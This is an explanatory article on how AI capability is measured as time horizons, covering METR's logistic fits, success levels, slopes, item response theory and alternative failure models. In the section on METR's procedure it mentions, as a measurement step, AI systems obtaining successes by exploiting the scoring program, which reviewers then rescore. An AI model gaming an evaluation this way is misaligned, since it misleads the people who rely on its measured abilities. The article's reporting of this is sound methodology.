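# Success levels, slopes and adaptive testing in measuring AI capability

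## How is an AI system's capability threshold defined and measured?

An AI system's capability threshold is the difficulty of the tasks it completes at a chosen rate, such as half the time. An AI system here means a trained neural network, such as GPT-5 or Claude, together with the software that lets it run commands, read files and see the results. The best-known threshold is the 50% time horizon of METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by its human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A 50% time horizon of two hours means, roughly, that the system succeeds half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the measure in March 2025. In the paper's updated figures,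 the time horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

METR's tasks vary widely in how long they take a person. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying the shell script among the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies thirtyfold, with custom code for graphics chips, takes eight hours. Suppose an AI system attempts each task ten times, and each attempt, or run, ends in success or failure. It might plausibly succeed ten times with the shell script, eight with the bug, five with the data conversion and none with the trading tool.

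Those success rates fall as tasks take humans longer. The success curve gives the probability of success as a function of task difficulty. A success level is a chosen probability on that curve, such as 50% or 80%. The threshold is the difficulty at which the curve crosses that level, and a time horizon is a threshold expressed in human time. The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. Two AI systems can have the same threshold and very different slopes. One may complete nearly every task shorter than an hour and almost none that are longer, while the other sometimes fails at five-minute tasks and occasionally finishes a day-long one.

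### Thresholds in psychophysics

Psychophysicists, who study how sensation depends on physical stimuli, have worked with such curves for much longer. In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber, a physiologist at Leipzig, defined sensory thresholds statistically, and Gustav Fechner built on that work. A statistical definition suits the senses because they have no sharp cutoff. A listener can hear a faint tone on one presentation and miss the same tone on the next. In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter picks a handful of intensities, from surely inaudible to surely audible, presents each many times in random order and records how often the listener hears the tone. The resulting curve is called the psychometric function. By convention, psychophysicists usually take the threshold to be the intensity that a person detects half the time.

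Real curves need not run all the way from 100% to zero. The general form of the psychometric function therefore has four parameters:

P(success) = g + (1 − g − λ) × F(x)

For tasks, x is the difficulty and F is a smooth S-shaped function that falls from 1 for very easy tasks to 0 for very hard ones. (For tones, F rises with loudness, because louder tones are easier to hear.) F has two parameters, a location, which is the difficulty at which F equals one half, and a slope. The guess rate g is the probability of succeeding by chance at a task that is far too hard, and it sets the floor of the curve. The lapse rate λ is the probability of failing even a very easy task, for example because of a moment's inattention in a person or a garbled command in an AI system, and it lowers the ceiling to 1 − λ.

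A multiple-choice test with four options has a guess rate of 0.25. If the lapse rate is 0.05, success falls from 95% on very easy tasks to 25% on very hard ones. At the location of F, where F is 0.5, success is 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 60%. Success drops to 50% on a harder task, where F is about 0.36. "The threshold" can therefore mean either the location of F or the point of 50% success, and the two coincide only when the guess rate equals the lapse rate, for instance when both are zero.

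### METR's procedure

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. The researchers wrote the remaining 66, which are single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, so that even the weak systems of 2019 would succeed at something. A program scores each task. METR converts continuous scores to success or failure using a cut-off that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the cut-off is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.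 It used tasks far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Each task then needs a measure of how long it takes a human. Professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience attempted the longer tasks in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR paid them bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the very short tasks. The original study used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks.

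METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, which means averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back. If three people take 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the arithmetic mean is 110 minutes and the geometric mean is 76 minutes, because the slowest time has less effect on the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues preferred it because human times spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted AI systems' success better than the arithmetic mean did.

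Discarding failed human attempts is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues concede that it makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, which people often failed more than half the time. Their reason for excluding these attempts was that many failures were unrelated to the task. People got bored, lacked the right expertise, or gave up early because the pay scheme rewarded moving on. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR also treats each human time as exact, and accounting for the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Each of these changes shifted the doubling time by less than 10%, so the horizons themselves are the less certain figures.

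The time a task takes also depends on who does it. On a handful of issues from METR's own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and AI systems' success was more consistent with the contractors' times. An hour of human time is therefore best read as an hour's work for a skilled newcomer.

Once the human times have been measured, the AI system attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of measurements, reports six runs per task, or around a thousand in total for each system. A run continues until the system submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Reviewers then look for successes that the system obtained by exploiting the scoring program, and rescore them where necessary. In psychophysics,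 this design is called the method of constant stimuli, in which a fixed set of difficulties is each presented several times, regardless of earlier results.

### Fitting the curve

To turn the runs into a curve, METR fits this formula to each AI system separately:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time of the task, and ln is the natural logarithm. The fit estimates h and the slope, β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The logarithm makes equal ratios of time count as equal steps, so going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. In terms of the four-parameter function, METR sets the guess rate and the lapse rate to zero and uses the logistic function for F. Some of the shortest tasks were multiple-choice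 questions with a 25% chance of a lucky answer, but Kwa and colleagues found that this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The formula becomes easier to work with after a small rearrangement:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln h − β ln t

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely and positive when success is more likely. The right side is a straight line in ln t, so a first fit can be drawn with a ruler. An invented AI system with 20 runs at each of six task lengths illustrates this.

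| Human time | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Log-odds | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 19 | 95% | 2.9 | 96% |
| 4 minutes | 18 | 90% | 2.2 | 88% |
| 15 minutes | 14 | 70% | 0.8 | 74% |
| 1 hour | 11 | 55% | 0.2 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 25% | −1.1 | 26% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 10% | −2.2 | 11% |

From one minute to sixteen hours, the log-odds fall by 5.1 while ln t rises by 6.9. Dividing the first by the second gives a slope β of about 0.75. A straight line with that slope through the middle of the six points crosses zero at about 60 minutes, which is h. Logistic regression, which picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable, gives nearly the same values.

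The success rate on the one-hour tasks alone was 55%, which would suggest a threshold somewhat above an hour. Joining only the one-hour and four-hour points puts the 50% crossing at about 75 minutes. The full fit gives 60 minutes, mainly because the system did a little worse at 15 minutes than the curve predicts. Results on tasks far from the threshold therefore affect the estimate, through the curve shape the analyst has assumed. A second invented system has 20, 20, 18, 10, 2 and 0 successes on the same tasks. Its slope is about 1.7, but its threshold is also one hour, so the two systems can't be distinguished by their 50% time horizons.

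Many of METR's tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a system that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR's actual fit therefore gives each task from a family of n a weight of 1/√n, so that large families do not dominate. The fit also includes regularisation, a penalty on extreme parameter values. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the regularisation had lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

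METR estimates the margin of error with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs from its own data, with replacement, and refits the curve, repeating this 10,000 times to see how much the horizon varies. The intervals are wide. For example, with the enlarged suite of January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480.

### The general definition

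Nothing in the idea of a time horizon depends on the logistic formula. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a definition that works for any falling curve. Suppose that tasks come from some population of tasks, and let p(t) be the probability that the AI system succeeds at a task drawn at random from those with human time t. For any success level q between 0 and 1, the q-time horizon is the inverse of that curve at q:

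th(q) = p⁻¹(q)

The time horizon th(q) is the human time t at which the success probability equals q. The success curve must fall strictly as t grows, or there could be several such times. For METR's logistic curve, th(q) = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β), which equals h at q = 0.5. METR's headline figure is the 50% time horizon, which its tasks can measure far more precisely than, say, the 99% horizon. The first invented system above has an 80% time horizon of about nine and a half minutes.

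Nguyen and Fithian use base-two logarithms in their curves, so their slopes are per doubling of human time. A slope of 0.75 per unit of the natural logarithm is about 0.52 per doubling.

Because the threshold is defined for "a task drawn at random", it describes a population of tasks and gives little information about any particular one. A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the system has an even chance on each task, or that it always completes half of them and always fails the other half. METR describes the truth as somewhere in between. On tasks that take humans from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run at about a third of the tasks, failed in every run at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60%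 expected if the runs were independent and succeeded with the fitted probabilities.

### Item response theory and the outside scale

METR's formula has a close relative in educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model, each test taker has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and

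P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

A pupil whose ability (θ) equals the difficulty of a question (b) has an even chance of answering it correctly. The tester knows neither number beforehand and works both out from the record of which pupils answered which questions correctly. If even strong pupils miss a question, it must be hard. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − b by each question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker pupils.

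An ability on an item response theory (IRT) scale has no meaning by itself. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero is. Kwa and colleagues solved this by replacing the difficulty with ln t, where t is the time the task takes a human. The ability is then ln h, where h is the system's time horizon in minutes or hours. They also fitted one slope per AI system, instead of the two-parameter model's one slope per item, because they had far fewer systems than tasks and wanted few parameters. With these changes, one system's horizon no longer depends on which other systems are in the data. However, they gave up some of IRT's tools for designing tests, including the Fisher information of single tasks, which measures how much one run can be expected to narrow an estimate.

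If all AI systems share a single slope, METR's formula becomes a Rasch model in which human time fixes the task difficulties in advance. Nguyen and Fithian call this general idea capability anchoring and cite the Lexile Framework for reading as an older example. They contrast it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an IRT measure that combines results from many benchmarks and has no outside scale. The index is broader, but its units are harder to interpret. *BRIDGE* (2026) instead describes learning task difficulty from AI systems' results, calibrating it against known human times, and using that calibration to predict human times for benchmarks that no one has timed people on.

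Measuring capability as a time horizon requires that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's longer tasks are generally harder for AI systems. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time accounts for about four fifths of the variation in average success. But the rise in difficulty is less steady. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated difficulty from the AI systems' results, it rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons have grown tenfold. In other domains, human time can be a poor guide to difficulty. METR found that it was only weakly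 related to AI success on video understanding tasks. An IRT ability estimate may still be informative in such cases, but converting it into hours is not.

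## How much does the chosen success level change the result?

Moving from one success level to another can change a time horizon severalfold or even thousandfold. For METR's logistic curve, the size of the change follows from the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A success rate of 80%, for example, means odds of 4 to 1. On METR's curve the odds depend on the human time t in a simple way:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

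With a slope β of 1, halving the human time doubles the odds. Replacing p with the chosen success level q and solving for t gives the q-horizon:

th(q) = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the slope doesn't affect the horizon. The bracket is 1/4 at 80%, 1/9 at 90% and 1/99 at 99%. With β = 1, the horizon at each level is that fraction of the 50% horizon. A smaller β, which means that success falls more gradually, raises these fractions to a higher power and widens the gap between levels. Two invented AI systems illustrate the size of this effect.

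| Success level | System A (h = 60 minutes, β = 1) | System B (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | 121 hours |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 12 hours |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 3.2 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 20 seconds |

System B's horizon is twelve times as long as system A's at 50% and nearly five times as long at 80%, but at 99% system A's is longer. The curves cross at tasks of about 87 seconds, where both systems succeed almost 98% of the time. Any two logistic curves with different slopes cross exactly once, so the ranking of two such systems always flips at some success level. If the slopes are equal, the curves never cross, and one system's horizon is the same multiple of the other's at every level.

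The ranking of real systems has also changed with the success level. Before GPT-5 was released, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50%, with 110 minutes to o3's 92. At 80%, however, o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest, with 20 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These differences are well inside METR's margins of error, and the reversal may be noise in the fitted slopes. Rankings can't reverse if all AI systems share a single slope, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that, of the methods it compared, a shared slope best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that a shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

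Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that measures of AI capability have no dependable unit, so the size of a gap between two systems means little, but that they should at least put systems in roughly the right order. If slopes do differ, even the order of systems by time horizon holds only for the success level used to measure it.

### Levels and trends

In March 2025 the best AI system in the study by Kwa and colleagues was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across all the systems they tested, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, with a margin of error of about 40 days. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to about a quarter, but the growth rate across systems was almost the same.

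Taking the logarithm of the q-horizon shows when this will happen:

ln th(q) = ln h − (1/β) × ln(q/(1 − q))

If β stays the same from one generation of AI systems to the next, the second term is constant and the horizons at all levels grow at the same rate. A stricter level then adds a fixed delay. A fourfold gap is two doublings, or about 14 months at the pace of 2019 to 2025. METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers, h and β, so the agreement between the doubling times of 212 and 213 days shows only that β had no clear trend in those years.

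Since then METR's pairs have moved further apart.

| AI system | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | just over 1 hour | about 10 |

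The last row, from March 2026, uses METR's enlarged task suite, while the other rows use the original. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated 14 AI systems on the larger suite. Most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals, although GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes. The rows are therefore not strictly comparable, but from the first to the last, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon between four- and fivefold.

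Part of this divergence may come from how METR fits the curve. For recent AI systems, METR found that other reasonable fits lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would fall from about ten to between three and four, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There is disagreement about how much, if anything, an 80% horizon read off a two-parameter curve means.

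METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar. That inference is risky for very high levels, where horizons are more sensitive to changes in the slope. Suppose that system B succeeds system A, and that the 50% horizon grows twelvefold while β falls from 1 to 0.6. The flatter slope makes B's 80% horizon 2.5 times shorter than it would have been with β at 1, and its 99% horizon 21 times shorter. As a result, the 99% horizon nearly halves from A to B, but an analyst who tracked only the 50% and 80% horizons would see strong growth in both.

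Growth has also become faster, so a given ratio now represents a shorter delay. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a work week on METR's updated measure, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a tenfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons represents a delay of about a year, slightly less than a fourfold gap represented in early 2025.

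Other choices can change a horizon as much as the success level does. When ErnestScribbler supposed that METR's human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3. Such an error changes the horizons at every success level by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratios between them. The choice of tasks can matter far more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, held the level at 80% and compared estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks with the horizons that OpenAI and Google had found for work inside their own companies. The METR-based estimates, which Naam derived from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By comparison, moving from 50% to 80% on METR's own tasks shortens the horizon by a factor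 of four to ten.

### Why 50%?

METR reports the 50% horizon mainly because it is the easiest to estimate reliably. One reason, which follows from the formula, is that the slope has no direct effect on the horizon at 50%, so a small error in the slope matters little. If system A's slope could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, with h fixed at 60 minutes, its 80% horizon would lie between 13 and 17 minutes, and its 99% horizon between 22 and 55 seconds. Sampling error also grows towards the ends of the curve.

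Psychophysicists choose their success levels largely according to the form of the test. The 50% convention suits tests in which listeners report whether they heard a tone. Many experiments instead play two intervals and ask which one contained the tone. Guessing alone then gives 50% correct, so a 50% threshold would be meaningless. The common choice is 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. With four intervals, guessing gives 25% and the halfway point is 62.5%.

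Some other success levels come from the method used. Vision researchers often fit an S-shaped curve called a Weibull curve, whose standard reference point is about 82% correct in a test with two alternatives. A popular rule for adjusting difficulty makes the next trial harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after each mistake. It settles at the difficulty where the chance of two correct answers in a row is one half, so the success rate is the square root of one half, or about 71%. Two laboratories can therefore report different thresholds for the same listener even when their results are consistent, and converting one threshold into the other requires the slope of the curve.

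All of these levels lie on the steep middle of the curve, where a small change in difficulty changes the success rate a lot. METR's longer tasks have a guess rate of practically zero, so its 50% level is the same halfway point that psychophysicists favour. Psychophysicists rarely try to measure a 99% threshold, because lapses of attention alone can keep a practised observer below it.

### Choosing a level for a purpose

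A level that is easy to measure need not be the one that matters to someone deciding whether to use an AI system. Suppose that handing over a task brings a gain V if the system succeeds and a loss L if it fails. On average the person comes out ahead when qV is greater than (1 − q)L, which means when

q > L/(V + L)

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the break-even success level is 50%. It rises to 80% if a failure loses four times as much as a success gains, and to 99% if it loses 99 times as much. For system A, the longest tasks worth delegating in these three cases are 60 minutes, 15 minutes and 36 seconds, respectively.

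The loss depends partly on how easily people can spot a failure. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's 2025 study, has pointed out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to check. Lewis gives the example of an autopilot's control inputs, which are useless unless their success rate is within a fraction of a percent of 100%.

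Lewis's opposite example is scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Low success levels make sense when failures are easy to detect and discard, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Four independent attempts with a 20% chance each give a 59% chance of at least one success, and ten attempts give 89%. For such work the 20% horizon may be the most relevant, and system B's lead is even larger there (121 hours to 4) than at the 50% horizon.

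These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in METR's data repeated runs at a task usually end the same way. If they always did, retrying a task would not improve the chance of success, though a researcher with many different problems could still expect to solve a fifth of them.

Low success levels are also hard to measure at the frontier, because a strong AI system's 20% horizon is longer than the tasks testers have. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time, which contained no task longer than 30 hours. A figure such as system B's 121 hours would be pure extrapolation.

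### What a 99% horizon would take

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to get reliable human times. System A, for example, has a 50% horizon of an hour, but finding its 99% horizon would require a large collection of tasks that take a person about half a minute.

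Kwa estimates that the collection would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human time. With 300 tasks, a system that fails 1% of tasks will fail about three and has a 5% chance of passing them all. With only 50 tasks, its chance of a perfect score is 61%, and a system that fails just 0.1% of tasks has a 95% chance. The tester would often be unable to tell the two systems apart, although one fails ten times as often. METR's entire January 2026 suite had fewer tasks than Kwa estimates are needed for a single range.

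More runs on the same tasks would not make up the shortfall. The 1% of failures may all come from one unusual kind of task, and if the suite contains none of that kind, repeating it will not reveal them. This is why Kwa asks for a diverse set of tasks as well as a large one.

Broken tasks are another obstacle. Suppose that 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible, because of a faulty scoring program or a missing file, and that system A otherwise performs as before. If we read the horizons off the observed success rates, the 50% horizon falls from 60 minutes to 58, the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 13.5, and the 95% horizon from 3.2 minutes to 1.9. There is no 99% horizon, because even a perfect system would score only 98%. Kwa concludes that every AI system's measured 99% horizon would then be zero, and that measuring it properly would require the share of broken or mislabelled tasks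 to be far below 1%.

### A constant rate of failure

Since horizons at high success levels are so hard to measure, one alternative is to calculate them from the 50% horizon using a theory of why AI systems fail. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed such a theory in May 2025. He supposed that an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute that a task would take a human. A long task is then like a series of short ones that the system must all complete. If a system has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has an 89% chance of getting through each ten-minute stretch, because 0.89 to the sixth power is about 0.5.

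Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon plays the part of the half-life. Success halves with each further h of human time:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to q and solving for t gives

th(q) = h × log₂(1/q)

This formula has no slope, so the ratio between the horizons at any two success levels is the same for every AI system, and the ranking of systems does not depend on the level. The next table gives each horizon as a fraction of the 50% horizon, under Ord's model and under METR's logistic curve with the slopes of systems A and B.

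| Success level | Constant failure rate | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 1/9 | 1/39 |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1/99 | 1/2,100 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/999 | 1/100,000 |

In Ord's model, each additional nine of reliability past 99% divides the horizon by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, AI would take about a year to go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length, and about four years to go from 50% to 99%.

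The model fit the data of March 2025 fairly well. It puts the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15, a difference well within the margin of error. It also fits the equal doubling times at 50% and 80%, since lowering the failure rate lengthens the horizons at all success levels by the same factor. But any other curve that kept its shape and only stretched as AI systems improved would fit them too.

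Later results fit less well. The model gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, against METR's 25, and gives Claude Opus 4.6 nearly four hours, against just over one. All the ratios between METR's 50% and 80% horizons listed earlier are larger than the 3.1 that a constant failure rate implies. Gus Hamilton tested the assumption directly by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, K, to Ord's formula:

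p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^K)

When K is 1, the failure rate is constant. When K is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so a system that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI system, typically around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon. Ord accepted that the failure rate is probably not constant.

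A falling failure rate can arise from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord had noted, so it need not mean that AI systems get more reliable as they work. For example, a system with a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and four hours on the rest would succeed on 55% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant, 55% at one hour would imply only 9% at four hours. The constant-rate model could therefore hold for each kind of task even though it doesn't fit the combined curve.

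We can't determine from METR's tasks whether the logistic or the Weibull curve gives the right 99% horizon, which is discouraging for anyone who needs one. In METR's comparison, the two curves predicted results on unseen task families about equally well, but according to Ord, the Weibull 99% horizon is only about a twentieth as long as the logistic one.

### Human reliability as the standard

Every horizon so far holds the success level fixed as tasks get longer, but people's own success rate falls with task length. METR's human participants succeeded at about half of the tasks that take around an hour and a half. The curve METR fitted to their attempts falls to 22% at 16 hours and, if extended that far, to about 3% at a month. A 50% success level for month-long tasks would thus hold an AI system to a much higher standard than METR's participants would have met. A proposal from around the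 start of 2026 therefore lets the success level vary with task length. It defines the horizon as the longest human time up to which an AI system is more reliable than people.

On METR's curves, this is the point where the AI system's curve crosses that of the human participants. If h and β describe the AI system, and H and B the participants, the crossing point t satisfies

ln t = (β ln h − B ln H)/(β − B)

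For GPT-5, h is 137 minutes and β is about 0.84. For the participants, H is 98 minutes and B is about 0.56. The curves cross at about four and a half hours, where both succeed roughly 36% of the time. GPT-5 is more reliable on shorter tasks, and the participants are more reliable on longer ones because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

Horizons measured this way doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. Much of the difference comes from the formula's denominator, β − B, which shrinks towards zero as an AI system's slope approaches that of the participants. As it shrinks, the crossing point moves rapidly outwards. If the slopes are equal and the AI system is ahead, the curves never cross and the horizon is infinite.

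Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this. Its slope was about 0.58, barely above the participants' 0.56, and its human-reliability horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI system released shortly before, had a horizon of 440 minutes. METR has run tasks that take 16 hours, but at 800,000 years both logistic curves are practically at zero, and where they cross depends on the second or third decimal place of the slopes.

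The proposal warned against reading much into the 444 billion minutes. It interpreted the figure as a sign that Claude Opus 4.5 had caught up with METR's participants across the suite's whole range of tasks, and that the measure badly needs better human data. Because METR's participants had often lacked a reason to persist, the proposal also recalculated the horizons on the assumption that properly motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell to 36 minutes, below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

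The author considers the date when AI systems overtake people more robust than the horizon of any one system. When the author fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, the stronger human standard moved the overtaking date only from early to late 2026. A reader objected that this kind of forecast requires the slopes of AI systems to approach the human slope steadily. The reader calculated that the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon, which depends only on the slope, varied between about 3.5 and 7 across a dozen OpenAI systems with no consistent direction. The author replied that the trend among OpenAI's systems was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the slopes were noisy and preferred to extrapolate the horizons themselves. The horizons are calculated from the same slopes, so extrapolating them does not remove the difficulty.

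## What does the slope of the success curve measure, and how well is it known?

The fitted slopes of recent AI systems are shallow. Claude Opus 4.5's slope is about 0.58, which means a task has to be eleven times shorter for the success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. A shallow slope may mean that the system is erratic, succeeding at a task on one attempt and failing at it on another. But the curve also flattens when tasks that take people equally long differ in how hard they are for AI, or when the human times are wrong, such as when a five-hour task is recorded as taking one hour.

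METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, in no runs on another third, and in some runs on the rest. This suggests that chance affects the outcomes less than differences between tasks do. Those differences account for at least two thirds of the variance, and chance for the rest. These figures somewhat exaggerate how fixed the outcomes are, because a model with a 90% chance of success on a task will succeed in six out of six runs about half the time.

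### How a spread of difficulty flattens the curve

To put numbers on this, give each task an effective length, which is the human time of an average task that is equally hard for AI. A one-hour task might be as hard as an ordinary seven-hour task, for example. Let b be the slope of the success curve for tasks of known difficulty, with effective length on the horizontal axis. Let s be the spread of difficulty, meaning the standard deviation of the logarithm of effective length among tasks with the same human time. The success rate at human time t is then an average over tasks:

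p(t) = average of σ(b(ln h − ln t − d))

Here d is the amount by which a task's difficulty exceeds the average for its human time, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each task has its own steep curve, shifted left or right by d. The average of many shifted curves is a flatter curve, and it is close to a logistic one with slope

β ≈ b/√(1 + 0.346b²s²)

The constant comes from a standard approximation. The logistic function σ(x) is nearly the same as the cumulative normal curve at 0.588x, and 0.588 squared is 0.346. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over a normal spread simply adds the variances, so the formula can also take this form:

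1/β² ≈ 1/b² + 0.346s²

The first term on the right comes from chance within a task and the second from differences between tasks. With b = 2 and s = 2, these terms are 0.25 and 1.38, so the fitted slope drops from 2 to about 0.78, mostly because of differences between tasks. The ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon rises from 2 to about 5.9. The table gives the fitted slope for other values, with the horizon ratio in brackets.

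| Slope for tasks of known difficulty (b) | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (4.0) | 0.86 (5.0) | 0.65 (8.5) |
| 2 | 2.00 (2.0) | 1.30 (2.9) | 0.78 (5.9) |
| 4 | 4.00 (1.4) | 1.56 (2.4) | 0.83 (5.3) |
| No chance at all | vertical (1.0) | 1.70 (2.3) | 0.85 (5.1) |

In the last column the fitted slope hardly changes once b reaches 2. Even a system that always got the same result on the same task would have a slope of only 0.85, and GPT-5's was 0.84. The values b = 2 and s = 2 also come close to METR's pattern of thirds. If a system with these values tried each task six times, then among tasks with a human time equal to the horizon, it would succeed every time on about 30%, fail every time on another 30% and have mixed results on the remaining 40%.

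Some of the spread comes from the task itself and some from how well a particular system suits a particular task. The IRT model of Nguyen and Fithian gives each task one difficulty for all AI systems. It also adds a correlation between runs by the same system at the same task, because a system can be unusually good at a task that a generally stronger system fails.

### Typical and marginal horizons

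An 80% horizon can include or leave out the spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length. In February, Jonas Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that this choice changes the answer by about a factor of ten. Moss refitted METR's data with an IRT model in which each task has its own difficulty and discrimination, then calculated two kinds of horizon. The typical 80% horizon is the human time at which the AI system has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal 80% horizon is the human time at which it has an 80% chance of success on a task drawn at random from those of that length.

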